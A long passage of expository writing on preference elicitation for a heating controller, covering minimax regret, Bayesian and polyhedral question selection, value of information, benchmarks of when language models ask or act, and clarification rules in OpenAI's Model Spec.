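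### A set of possible weights, or a probability for each

One way to record the answers so far is to keep the set of all weights that fit them. At first, w could be anything from 0 to 1. If the user prefers A to C, w must be greater than 1 − w, so the controller deletes every weight below 0.5. If the user also prefers B to A, the controller deletes every weight above 0.545, and B is best for all the weights that remain. With three goals, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line, and each answer cuts off part of the triangle along a straight edge. With four or more goals, they form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces.

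The other kind of record is a probability distribution over the weights. The controller starts with a distribution called the prior, and updates it after each answer as Burnat's program does. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Weights that fit the answer badly become less probable, but none are ruled out.

Suppose the controller starts with every value of w equally likely, and the user picks A over C. The table compares a hard cut, which deletes weights, with an update based on the logistic model of errors (β = 20).

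| | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 45% | 10% | 44% |
| After a hard cut | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| After a probability update | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |

The two records hardly differ after one answer, but they can differ a great deal once the user makes a mistake.

The prior is a guess, and one that looks reasonable can have strange implications. For example, treating every w as equally likely implies a one-in-four chance that the user would pay more than €22.50 for a degree.

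### Limiting the worst case

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, offered a way to choose without a prior, and much of the later work builds on it. They argue that designers can seldom find a sensible prior for a wide range of users, but can more easily set limits on the weights. Some clients also want a guarantee. Companies that used such software for purchasing objected to the risk of missing savings, even when it was small.

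Their method uses the maximum regret of an option, which is the most value a user could lose by getting it instead of the best one, over all the weights still possible:

maximum regret = largest value of (value of the best option − value of this option)

The minimax-regret option is the one with the smallest maximum regret. Before any question, the heating options compare as follows:

| Option | Worst case for this option | Best option in that case | Maximum regret |
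|---|---|---|---|
| A | w = 0 | C | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | w = 1 | A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| C | w = 1 | A | 1 − 0 = 1 |

B is the cautious pick, although it is the best option for only a tenth of the possible weights. It would also help to set reasonable limits on the weights. If a degree is assumed to be worth between €2 and €30 to the user, B's maximum regret falls to 0.28 before the user answers any questions.

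The controller can now work out what each question would achieve:

| Question | Answer | Weights left | New pick | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | A | 0.5 to 1 | A | 0.05 |
| A or C? | C | 0 to 0.5 | C | 0.05 |
| A or B? | A | 0.545 to 1 | A | 0 |
| A or B? | B | 0 to 0.545 | C | 0.09 |
| B or C? | B | 0.444 to 1 | A | 0.11 |
| B or C? | C | 0 to 0.444 | C | 0 |

"A or C?" has the smallest worst-case loss. If the user picks A, the loss is largest at w = 0.5, where B is worth 0.55 and A is worth 0.5. That user pays €18 for 2 degrees that are worth €15 to them, a loss of €3.

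In the fourth row, the user has just said they prefer B to A, but the cautious pick is C, because very low weights on warmth are still possible and B would lose up to 0.4 against C. Few users would understand why the controller responded to "B" by turning the heating down to 17°C, so it should ask "B or C?" first.

If the user is willing to answer two questions, "A or B?" becomes a better first question than "A or C?". It brings the maximum regret down to zero after one question if the user answers A, and after two otherwise, while "A or C?" always requires a second question. A rule that plans only one question ahead can't account for this, but Boutilier and colleagues found that planning several questions ahead was feasible only for very small problems.

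Even looking one question ahead takes too long when there are many options, so Boutilier and colleagues tested shortcuts. In one, "halve the largest gap", the system always asks about the number with the widest range of possible values. This guarantees steady progress but can waste questions on combinations that no available product has. In another, "current solution", the system asks only about the minimax-regret option and the rival that causes its maximum regret. In the heating example, it would ask the person to compare B with A, which is not the best single question but is quick to find.

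The researchers tested the shortcuts on a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers. The "current solution" shortcut reduced the average minimax regret from 18% of the best achievable value to under 2% after 80 questions. That is a lot of questions to ask someone renting a car, and the simulated users never made a mistake. Each question was about whether one number lay above or below a limit, which the software could present as a gamble. The researchers expected the shortcut to work with plain choices too but did not test this.

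The best question can also be the best recommendation. If the controller could show the user just two settings and let them take either, it should show A and C, because nobody would then lose more than 0.05. The best question also asks the user to choose between A and C. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) reports that this link holds under very general conditions, with either regret or probabilities. A shopping site can therefore learn about its customers while showing them things they may want to buy.

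### Cutting the set evenly when there are more goals

Polyhedral methods choose questions to shrink the set of possible weights. The best-known one, which Olivier Toubia and others developed for marketing surveys, looks for two products whose comparison cuts the remaining set roughly in half, through its centre and across its longest direction. It works well in practice, but Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that nobody has proved that it always converges to the user's true weights. Successive cuts can be almost parallel, which makes the set thinner without making it much shorter.

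Their own method fixes the directions of the cuts beforehand:

1. Find the smallest ball that contains all the weights still possible.
2. Plan a set of cuts through its centre, all at right angles to each other. Three goals need two cuts, because the third weight follows from the other two.
3. For each cut, construct two options that would be equally good for a user whose weights lie exactly on it, and ask the user to choose.
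4. Keep the part of the set that fits the answers and start again.

With N goals, where N is at least three, each round of N − 1 questions shrinks the radius of the ball to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) of its previous size, which is 71% for three goals. Starting from no information, 20 questions about three goals are guaranteed to bring all the remaining sets of weights within 0.05 of each other. For five goals, the same guarantee requires 100 questions.

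These are worst cases, and the set will usually shrink faster. The proof is an advance, but it doesn't show that the new method needs fewer questions than the old one. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with this kind of value function, the two methods converged at comparable rates. Wei and colleagues also note that committing to a whole round of cuts may make each question less effective on average. The new method has to make up options to fit the cuts, so the user may be comparing ones that aren't available.

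### Choosing by expected regret or by information

With a probability distribution, the controller can use the average loss instead of the worst one. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) adapts the "current solution" shortcut this way. It assumes that a user perceives the true difference in value between two options plus a random error that follows a bell curve, and picks whichever seems better. After each update, the software calculates each option's average loss to each rival, counting the loss as zero wherever the rival is worse. It takes the option whose largest average loss is smallest, and asks the user to compare it with the rival that causes that loss.

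If every w is equally likely, B loses 0.11 on average to A and 0.09 to C, while A and C each lose 0.25 to the other. The software would therefore pick B again and ask "A or B?" It stops when the largest average loss of its current pick falls below a chosen fraction of the starting value. The average of 0.11 depends on the prior, and a user with an extreme w can still lose the maximum of 0.5.

The system can also choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about w:

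information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if w were known

If the user has a probability p of giving one of two answers, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is one bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. The second term in the formula for information gain is the uncertainty that comes from random errors, which carry no information about w. With β = 20 and every w equally likely, "A or C?" gains 0.88 bits, "A or B?" gains 0.78 and "B or C?" gains 0.73. "A or C?" gains the most mainly because A and C differ more than the other pairs, so the user makes fewer errors.

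However, the question that reduces uncertainty most may not improve the decision at all. Suppose the user has picked A over C and, to keep the numbers simple, never makes a mistake. The weight is then between 0.5 and 1, and the controller's pick is A. It could ask one of two questions next:

| Question | Information gain | Could the answer change the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C for €42 or 21°C for €87? | 1 bit | No |
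| 19°C for €42 or 21°C for €60? | 0.44 bits | Yes |

The question in the top row is whether a degree is worth €22.50. It splits the remaining weights in half, but the controller will choose A whatever the user says. The other question is "A or B?" There is a 10 in 11 chance that the user will answer A, so the answer gives less information on average, but an answer of B would save the user from paying for warmth they don't think is worth the money.

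Calvo Pascual and Mazurek found a similar pattern in simulations with 15 options and moderately noisy answers. After 30 comparisons, always choosing the question that most reduced the overall error in the scores had identified the best option in 61% of runs, the same as choosing questions at random. Concentrating questions on the leading option had identified the best option in 68%.

A system can avoid this problem by choosing questions for their expected value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes this criterion as common and appealing, but too slow to compute exactly when there are many items.

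Much of the software that searches for good designs uses simpler rules to choose questions. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of about 20 such programs. Only three take their own uncertainty into account when choosing questions, and eight choose at random.

### What one wrong answer does

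Suppose a user would pay €12 a degree, and so should get A, but taps C by mistake when the controller asks "A or C?" They answer everything else correctly. The table shows both kinds of record, this time assuming that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, however far apart the options are.

| Answer | Weights left after hard cuts | Pick after hard cuts | A is best | B is best | C is best |
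|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | B | 45% | 10% | 44% |
| C over A (mistake) | 0 to 0.5 | C | 9% | 11% | 80% |
| B over C | 0.444 to 0.5 | B | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| A over B | none | none | 81% | 11% | 9% |

With hard cuts, the controller would stop after the second answer, because B is best for every weight that remains. It would calculate a maximum regret of zero, but the user would lose €6. It would never ask the question in the last row, because the remaining weights would all predict the same answer. Boutilier and colleagues designed their strategies never to ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This keeps the set of weights from becoming empty, but it also prevents the system from detecting a mistake. With probabilities, the best option is still uncertain after two answers, and the third changes the controller's choice back to A.

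*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of wrong answers, using simulated users who got 10% of their answers wrong. Each system had to find the best of 1,000 options. The third column is a rough calculation of how often a user would answer that many questions without a mistake.

| Goals | Minimax regret: questions | No mistakes | Minimax regret: found best | Error-tolerant: questions | Error-tolerant: found best | Bayesian: questions | Bayesian: found best |
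|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 62% | 60% | 10.7 | 100% | 12.1 | 97% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 44% | 34% | 22.2 | 100% | 17.9 | 99% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 28% | 34% | 30.4 | 97% | 26.5 | 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17% | 28% | 35.9 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% |

With three or four goals, the minimax-regret system succeeded about as often as the user answered every question correctly, or less often, so a single wrong answer was usually enough to spoil the result. With five or six goals, it succeeded somewhat more often than the user answered without a mistake.

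The comparison is a little unfair to minimax regret. The other systems asked at least about twice as many questions, and the researchers counted any option except the best as a failure, even though the second-best of 1,000 may be almost as good. Real people also make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal, and those mistakes do less harm. But the gap is so large that I expect most of it would remain in a fairer test, and designers should not rely on hard cuts alone with human users.

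The error-tolerant method in the table does not need a prior. It starts with 4,000 random sets of weights and counts how many of the user's answers each set contradicts. It keeps the sets whose count is within two of the lowest, and chooses the next question from options that are best for some of the remaining sets. It stops when one option is best for all of them. Escamocher and colleagues preferred this to the Bayesian method mainly because it took 0.04 seconds per question instead of 3 to 5. The difference matters with 1,000 options, but the heating controller has only one unknown weight and can do the Bayesian update instantly.

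This tolerance requires extra questions. In the heating example, even a user who never made a mistake would have to choose A over B three times before the method ruled out every weight that favours B. The method also assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. That fits slips like tapping the wrong button, which the user probably won't repeat, but a user who has misunderstood what 19°C feels like will give the same wrong answer three times.

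Polyhedral methods have their own repairs, and Wei and colleagues describe two. In Bertsimas and O'Hair's method, the software allows that a limited number of past answers may need to be reversed. Sauré and Vielma's method replaces the polyhedron with a bell-shaped probability distribution. None of these repairs can correct a consistent bias such as the prominence effect.

People can also change their minds. Bourdache and colleagues object that methods based on hard cuts don't allow for this. A simple remedy is to store the answers as well as the remaining weights, so that the user can withdraw an answer and the controller can recalculate which weights remain.

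### ALEC: concentrating on the leading option

A system can also skip the weights and estimate a score for each option directly. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek do this in ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons). It uses ratio questions like those of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, but asks about options instead of goals, for example whether one option is twice as good as another. With n options, it works as follows:

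1. Ask n comparisons that connect all the options, either directly or through a chain of others.
2. Find the scores that best fit the ratios, by least squares on their logarithms.
3. Rank the options by score.
4. Compare the leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet met. If it has met them all, do the same for the option in second place, and so on.
5. Update the scores and the ranking, and go back to step 4 unless it is time to stop.

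The ranking can change after any answer. If a new option moves to the top, the next questions compare it with the remaining alternatives. ALEC leaves comparisons between two poor options for last and usually doesn't reach them.

To decide when to stop, ALEC calculates an upper limit on the probability that some rival is better than the leader by more than a tolerance, normally 5%. For each rival, it computes

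t = (log of leader's score − log of rival's score + 0.051) / (s × √R)

and looks up the probability of a value below −t in Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The 0.051 is the 5% tolerance on a logarithmic scale. The number s is the typical size of the user's errors, which ALEC estimates from a starting assumption and from how well the ratios fit together. R measures how indirect the connection between the two options is. It works like electrical resistance, with each comparison as a resistor of one unit. A single chain of four comparisons has a resistance of 4, and adding a direct comparison reduces it to 0.8.

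ALEC adds up each rival's probability of beating the leader and stops when the total is 10% or less. The true probability that at least one rival beats the leader can't be higher than this total, but it can be lower, because the sum counts a case twice if two rivals both beat the leader.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate this using a published set of comparisons between seven drinks and a tolerance of zero. After six starting comparisons, water leads and the total is 35%. Coffee has half water's score and contributes about 7 percentage points. Milk has a quarter of water's score but contributes just as much, because only a chain of four comparisons connects it to water. Comparing water with tea, which is in the middle of that chain, lowers the total to 14%. Comparing water with beer then lowers it to 5%, and ALEC stops after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

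In simulations with 11 and 15 options, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek allowed up to 2n more comparisons after the first n, where n is the number of options. The stopping rule cut these by 11–36%, and by the least when the answers were noisiest. The cap eliminated more comparisons than the stopping rule, since with 15 options it limits the user to 45 of the 105 possible. ALEC found the best option nearly as often with 45 comparisons as a system that asked all 105 (75% against 76% at moderate noise).

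Among the runs that the rule stopped, at most 9.5% ended with a loss above the tolerance, within the target of 10%. But the rule stopped only 28–70% of runs. The others reached the cap without meeting the target, so a system should tell the user whether the rule or the cap ended the questions. The rule also depends on its starting assumption about the size of the errors. When the researchers assumed smaller errors but the answers were very noisy, that share rose from 9.5% to over 17%.

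ALEC is most useful for choosing from a long list of options that are hard to break down into goals. It wouldn't help the heating controller this week, because three options make only three pairs and the starting comparisons would use them all. It also doesn't estimate the value of a degree, so it would have to start again next week.

### The assumed value function and the missing users

All the methods that use weights assume the form of the value function in advance. Escamocher and colleagues use a weighted sum, as do Wei and colleagues when there are several goals. Bourdache and colleagues allow other formulas, but the designer must choose one beforehand. Boutilier and colleagues let goals interact in small groups, so that a degree's value can depend on the size of the bill, but the designer must specify the groups. ALEC avoids this assumption by scoring whole options, though it still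 assumes that the user's ratios reflect a fixed score for each option.

The guarantees hold only if the formula is correct. For example, a user who finds 17°C too cold might value the first two degrees above it at €12 each and the next two at only €5 each. This user prefers A to C, since the four extra degrees are worth €34 to them and cost €30. The controller then picks A and calculates that the user can lose at most €3. But B would be €8 better, because going from 19°C to 21°C costs €18 and is worth only €10 to them.

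Quadt and colleagues replace the formula with a decision tree, which divides the possible results into regions such as "below 18°C" and learns how much the user likes each one. A tree can represent a user like this, and the user can read and object to it. They tested the method on artificial problems and a car-design problem.

Few of these methods have been tested with real users. Boutilier, Bourdache, Escamocher, Wei and their colleagues all report simulations, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek call a trial with people their main next step. Exceptions include the job-choice experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues and a trial in which 40 people used a minimax-regret system to look for rented accommodation. Simulated users have fixed weights from the start and never get bored. A real person who is still working out how much warmth matters to them may give different answers if the questions come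 in a different order, and an adaptive system changes the order for every user.

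## Deciding whether to ask, when to ask and when to stop

The controller doesn't need to ask the user anything if every possible answer would lead to the same setting.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a test. For each preference the user might have, the system lists the options that are best under it, including ties. What it should do next depends on the lists:

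| Result | What to do | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| At least one option is on every list | Act | The rate is between €10 and €20 a degree, so A is always best |
| Every list has an option, but no option is on all of them | Ask | The rate is between €5 and €12, so A, B or C could be best |
| No option meets the requirements | Propose a change | The user insists on at least 20°C and at most €45 |

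The same test works when it is unclear how to combine several people's wishes. Flatmates may not have agreed whether to choose the apartment with the highest total score or the one that is best for the least satisfied person. If the same apartment is best by both measures, they can choose it without settling that question.

When no option is feasible, learning how much a degree matters to the user won't make one feasible. In the tasks that Li and colleagues designed, each permitted change has a known penalty, so the system can calculate which change has the lowest. The heating controller has no such penalties, so it can list the correction sets, but the user has to choose between them. Proposing a change is therefore also a way of asking about the trade-off.

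### Unnecessary questions and premature actions

Li and colleagues used the test to build a benchmark of 4,320 tasks, published in October 2026. The tasks involve sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching the members of two groups, and they come in pairs. In one pair, for example, both tasks hide how somebody ranks two neighbouring items, but that ranking affects the best choice in only one of them. A model that asks whenever information is missing will therefore get one task in each such pair wrong. Exact solvers supplied the correct decisions.

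OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 92.57% of the tasks. Of its 321 failures, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Half of all the tasks were of this kind, so it failed on 14% of them, but on less than 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a change. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on tasks where acting was justified.

The benchmark penalizes a needless question as much as a wrong action. For the heating user, the question wastes a few seconds, while the wrong setting could waste several euros. Most of GPT-6 Astra's errors are needless questions, which are less harmful than wrong actions, at least if the user is there to answer.

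The researchers then repeated 2,160 of the tasks with different instructions about the form of the answer. These are GPT-6 Astra's results:

| Instructions | Correct decision | Correct decision and accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.59% | 50.79% |
| Required fields spelled out | 94.58% | 94.40% |
| Fields spelled out, plus evidence | 97.59% | 97.45% |

The 50.79% mostly reflects unclear instructions. In the full set, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change in all 720 tasks that needed one, but the checking program rejected all its answers because they left out a field that the original instructions didn't consistently require.

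The improvement in the decisions is more surprising, because the facts and the rules were the same each time. The model had to give the best action under each possible preference as part of its evidence, so it was in effect writing out the shared-action test. When the same apartment is listed under both preferences, it is clear that there is no need to ask. This may not be the whole explanation, since spelling out the fields also helped on average, and the effect varied with the type of task. Reminding models that they could ask or propose a change made little further difference.

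A designer who uses a language model should therefore have it list the best option for each possible preference before it decides whether to ask. For the heating controller, a few lines of ordinary code can find these options exactly.

Models make the opposite error when the request is vague. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulated shopper who wanted a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The model could ask questions until it was ready to start, and was then scored on whether it ranked the right task first among 15 candidates. On average, 14 models did so 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in office work and 32% in coding. People in the same setting did so 48% of the time. The GPT-5.4 models typically stopped asking after one or two turns.

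These models were older than GPT-6 Astra and ran with little or no reasoning, so newer ones may do better. A difference between the tasks could also explain the opposite errors. Li and colleagues' prompts show the model which preference is missing, while Dai and colleagues' models had to detect that "something to keep him busy" leaves out almost everything.

### What an answer is worth

The shared-action test does not measure how much an answer would matter. If the user picks A over C, B is still best for some of the remaining weights, so the test requires another question. But a user who gets A when B would be better loses at most €3.

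The value of information does take this into account. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for a question as

value of a question = average value of the best option after the answer − value of the best option now

Suppose again that w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, so A and C are each worth 0.5 on average and B is worth 0.55. If the controller acts now, it should pick B.

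If it asks "A or C?" and the user picks A, w is between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75, so A is worth 0.75 on average. If the user picks C, w averages 0.25, so C is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on average. The question is therefore worth 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20.

A controller given the exact value of w would also give B to users whose w is between 0.444 and 0.545, and would average 0.7525. All questions after the first can therefore add at most 0.0025 in total.

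For a user with w = 0.5, a difference of 0.01 in value is worth 60 cents. At that rate, the first question is worth €12 and everything after it is worth at most 15 cents, so the controller should ask "A or C?" and then stop.

If 10% of answers are wrong, a user who picks A has a 90% chance of a weight that averages 0.75 and a 10% chance of one that averages 0.25. A is then worth 0.70, so the gain from the first question falls from 0.20 to 0.15. A second question becomes more useful because it can catch a mistake. Asking "A or B?" after an answer of A, or "B or C?" after an answer of C, now adds 0.011, or about 65 cents.

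The general rule is to ask as long as the best available question is worth more than the user's effort in answering it. If one option is best under every possible preference, no question has any value, and the rule gives the same result as the shared-action test. ALEC's stopping bound doesn't include the user's effort. Minimax regret measures only the worst case, and a user who wants a guarantee may think a second question is justified because they could still lose €3 after answering "A or C?"

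A calculation for one week also undervalues an answer that the controller can reuse. If much the same choice came up in 20 weeks of a winter, removing the remaining uncertainty would be worth up to €3 instead of 15 cents.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn what is worth asking. But the participants knew what they were aiming for because they had a picture to match, unlike a heating user who has never thought about the price of a degree.

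### Unusual users and the cost of a question

The value of information is an average over the users the designer expects, so relying on it can disadvantage unusual users. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model an assistant that must settle several yes-or-no details and may ask the user about some of them. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as budget and luxury travellers, but sometimes departs from the group's usual choice. Each question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess.

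Suppose a trip has ten details, each traveller departs from their group's taste on one detail in ten, and 70% are budget travellers. If the assistant asks nothing, it should plan a budget trip for everybody:

| | Budget traveller: wrong details | Luxury traveller: wrong details | Average score (10 − questions − wrong details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 1 | 9 | 6.6 |
| One question | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

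The question helps mainly because the answer indicates which group the traveller belongs to, which helps the assistant with the other nine details. It raises the average score even though the budget travellers would have been better off without it. If 90% of travellers were on a budget, the average score would be 8.2 with no questions and still 7.4 with one. The assistant would therefore ask nothing, and it would get nine of the ten details wrong for the remaining 10% of travellers. Park and colleagues show that a designer who cares about inequality between users should have the assistant ask more.

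A heating company could easily make this mistake. If most of its customers would pay about €12 a degree, its controllers might start with A and never ask, which would be expensive for the households that can least afford it. To avoid this, the company could ask every customer one question at installation, even if the average gain doesn't justify asking.

The penalties these calculations assign to questions and wrong guesses are also uncertain. Park and colleagues assume theirs, and a designer who thought a question was half as bad as a wrong guess would ask more often. How disruptive a question is also depends on when it arrives. A notification that takes two seconds to answer at breakfast could wake the user at three in the morning. A controller could postpone a question until the user next touches the thermostat, when they are already thinking about the heating.

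### Acting first and accepting corrections

REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, applies the same calculation to requests in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published it in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
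2. It drafts some questions and simulates how the user would answer each one if each guess were true.
3. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, drafts an action and estimates how well the action would serve the user.
4. The value of asking is the average of these estimates, minus the cost of reading the question and answering it.
5. REVOIR asks if this is higher than the value of acting immediately, and otherwise acts.

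The value of acting immediately depends on whether the user can respond to a mistake. If they can,

value of acting = value of the first attempt + chance of a correction × (value after the correction − cost of the correction)

A correction gives the system information, just as an answer does, but the user has to make one only when the first attempt is wrong.

The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, in which a household assistant had to discover preferences such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5–51.5%.

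REVOIR with examples also beat a system that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Asking fewer questions can't explain that by itself. Without the examples, REVOIR asked an eleventh as many questions as that system but only about equalled it, so the examples probably helped it guess preferences it hadn't asked about. The task is a weak test of how REVOIR handles the burden of interrupting people, because the researchers set the penalty for asking a question almost to zero, to match systems that ignored it, and all the users were simulated.

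The evidence on corrections comes from a separate test with ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR running on a small model asked up to 5.6 questions per conversation when users could not correct its answers. Letting users correct them brought the total of questions and corrections to between two and four, and the answers were slightly better. For the other methods, allowing corrections raised that total. Longer reasoning was no substitute for the calculation, since GPT-5.4 mini asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning settings.

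These simulated users noticed wrong answers straight away. A heating user may not. Suppose the controller is 80% sure that its planned setting is right, and that answering a question or correcting the setting costs the user 30 cents' worth of effort. Two mistakes are possible:

| User's rate | Setting they get | Better setting | Loss over the week | When they notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12 a degree | B | A | €6 | Within hours, because they feel cold |
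| €6 a degree | A | B | €6 | When the bill arrives |

A loss of €6 a week is less than 4 cents an hour. If the risk is that the user will be too cold, acting first costs an average of about 7 cents (20% of 34 cents), much less than the 30 cents for asking. If the risk is that the user will overspend, acting first costs an average of €1.20 (20% of €6), so the controller should ask.

If the controller learns only from corrections, this difference will also make its estimate of w drift upwards, because it will get many corrections from people who are cold and few from people who are spending too much. The learning thermostats that Alan and colleagues tested relied on temperature changes in this way. Displaying the week's expected cost next to the temperature would help users notice sooner that they are spending too much.

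Some actions cannot be undone. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted all the files (OpenAI, 2025). In such cases, even a small chance of misunderstanding justifies a question.

### Before the cold week or during it

At installation, the user can look at old bills, talk to the rest of the household and take ten minutes over the answer, but they have to imagine the cold week.

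Answers given in advance can also go out of date. Lenz and Schoop (2019), in *Assessment of Multi-Criteria Preference Measurement Methods for a Dynamic Environment*, discuss negotiators, who usually have to state their preferences before the talks begin. New issues and offers then appear that the original answers don't cover. Lenz and Schoop want a method that can add or remove a goal or an option without repeating all the questions, and that lets people revise earlier answers easily. A stored rate in euros per degree meets these requirements fairly well because it doesn't depend on which options are available. If the user starts to care about noise, the controller needs a new rate only for noise.

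A user asked during the cold week can compare real options and knows what 19°C feels like. But the question interrupts them, and whoever is at home may answer for everybody. The answer may also come late. If the user takes three days to reply to "A or C?", the controller can act on the answer for only four of the seven days, and the question's value falls from about €12 to €7.

The timing of the question can also influence the answer. Lenz and Schoop cite the theory that people find an option more attractive when they are about to lose it, so a message that 21°C is available "only until 6 p.m." could make the user want it more. They also cite the theory that people value an option more once they have chosen it. Asking on Sunday whether B was the right choice would therefore probably produce too many yeses.

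### An initial rate, triggers and a default

The controller can combine the two approaches:

1. At installation, ask for the trade-off rate, using fixed temperatures and bills. Store an interval that fits the answers instead of a single number.
2. Each week, find the best option for every rate in the interval. If it is always the same, select it.
3. Otherwise, calculate how much a question would gain, and ask only if this is more than the interruption costs.
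4. Ask again if there are signs that the interval is wrong or out of date.
5. Give every question a deadline and say what will happen if the user doesn't reply.

Suppose the answers at installation fit any rate from €7 to €10 a degree, all equally likely. In the cold week, B is best below €9 and A is best above it. The average rate is €8.50, so without a question the controller should pick B. One time in three, the rate is above €9 and A would be better, by €1 on average. A perfect answer to "A or B?" is therefore worth 33 cents, barely more than the 30 cents the interruption costs. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is worth only 17 cents, and the controller should pick B without asking.

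If the interval ran from €4 to €14 instead, knowing the exact rate would be worth €2.90. The controller should then ask about this week's options or ask a matching question, which would also narrow the interval for later weeks.

Step 4 is necessary because the calculation assumes that the true rate is somewhere in the interval. The controller should doubt this if:

- the user overrides its setting twice in the same direction;
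- the temperatures or bills go beyond those in the original question;
- somebody moves in, or a baby or an illness changes what the household needs.

One override is weak evidence, since the user may just have come in from the snow.

If the user has never answered a question, B is a sensible default because it has the smallest maximum regret. The user can also still move up to A or down to C for the rest of the week. If the controller has a stored interval, the default should be the option with the highest average value over that interval. In both cases, the default must not go below any minimum temperature the user has set, because a dangerously cold house may cause irreversible harm.

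The question can include the default: "The heating will stay at 19°C this week, which costs about €42. For €18 more, it can be 21°C. Reply by 6 p.m. if you want to change it."

The controller shouldn't count silence as a choice of B, because the user may not have seen the message. If it narrowed the interval every time nobody replied, it would end up with a precise estimate of a rate the user had never confirmed. The user may also be away. An empty house doesn't need to be at 19°C, so a controller with a motion sensor should check whether anybody is home before it applies the default.

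### Published rules for deployed assistants

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the shared-action test, because the assistant doesn't need to ask when the same action is right under every assumption. The spec gives no threshold for asking when the right action depends on the assumption.

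OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version tells the model to cover all the plausible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and to seek clarification as needed. A model can easily cover several meanings in a paragraph of advice, but the heating controller can't set the house to 17°C and 21°C at once.

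The new rules also call for a check when the request is clear but the user might not endorse it on reflection. One example Mowshowitz quotes is an angry email the user may regret sending. The assistant can raise the concern, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made".

The shared-action test would miss such cases because it doesn't check whether the user's stated requirements are still what they want. Suppose the user tells the controller to keep the house at 21°C all week, without knowing that the price of energy has doubled. The instruction leaves only one option, so under the test the controller would carry it out. Under OpenAI's rule, the controller would first tell the user that the week will now cost €120, then follow the instruction if the user still wants it to.

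## Helping a user who has no settled preference

A tenant in their first week in a new flat may be unable to answer "A or B?", however carefully the controller chose the question, because they don't yet know how 19°C feels in these rooms or whether a cold bedroom will get damp. If they answer anyway, the controller will base its trade-off rate on a guess.

Even people with strong feelings about a goal may not have put a price on it. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a study in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was compared with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups rated a death from alcoholism at about nine-tenths of the standard, so the sums they implied differed by a factor of 100. The groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but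 their answers were almost no guide to how much money they thought each loss was equivalent to. The tenant may likewise know that they hate being cold without knowing how much money a degree of warmth is worth to them.

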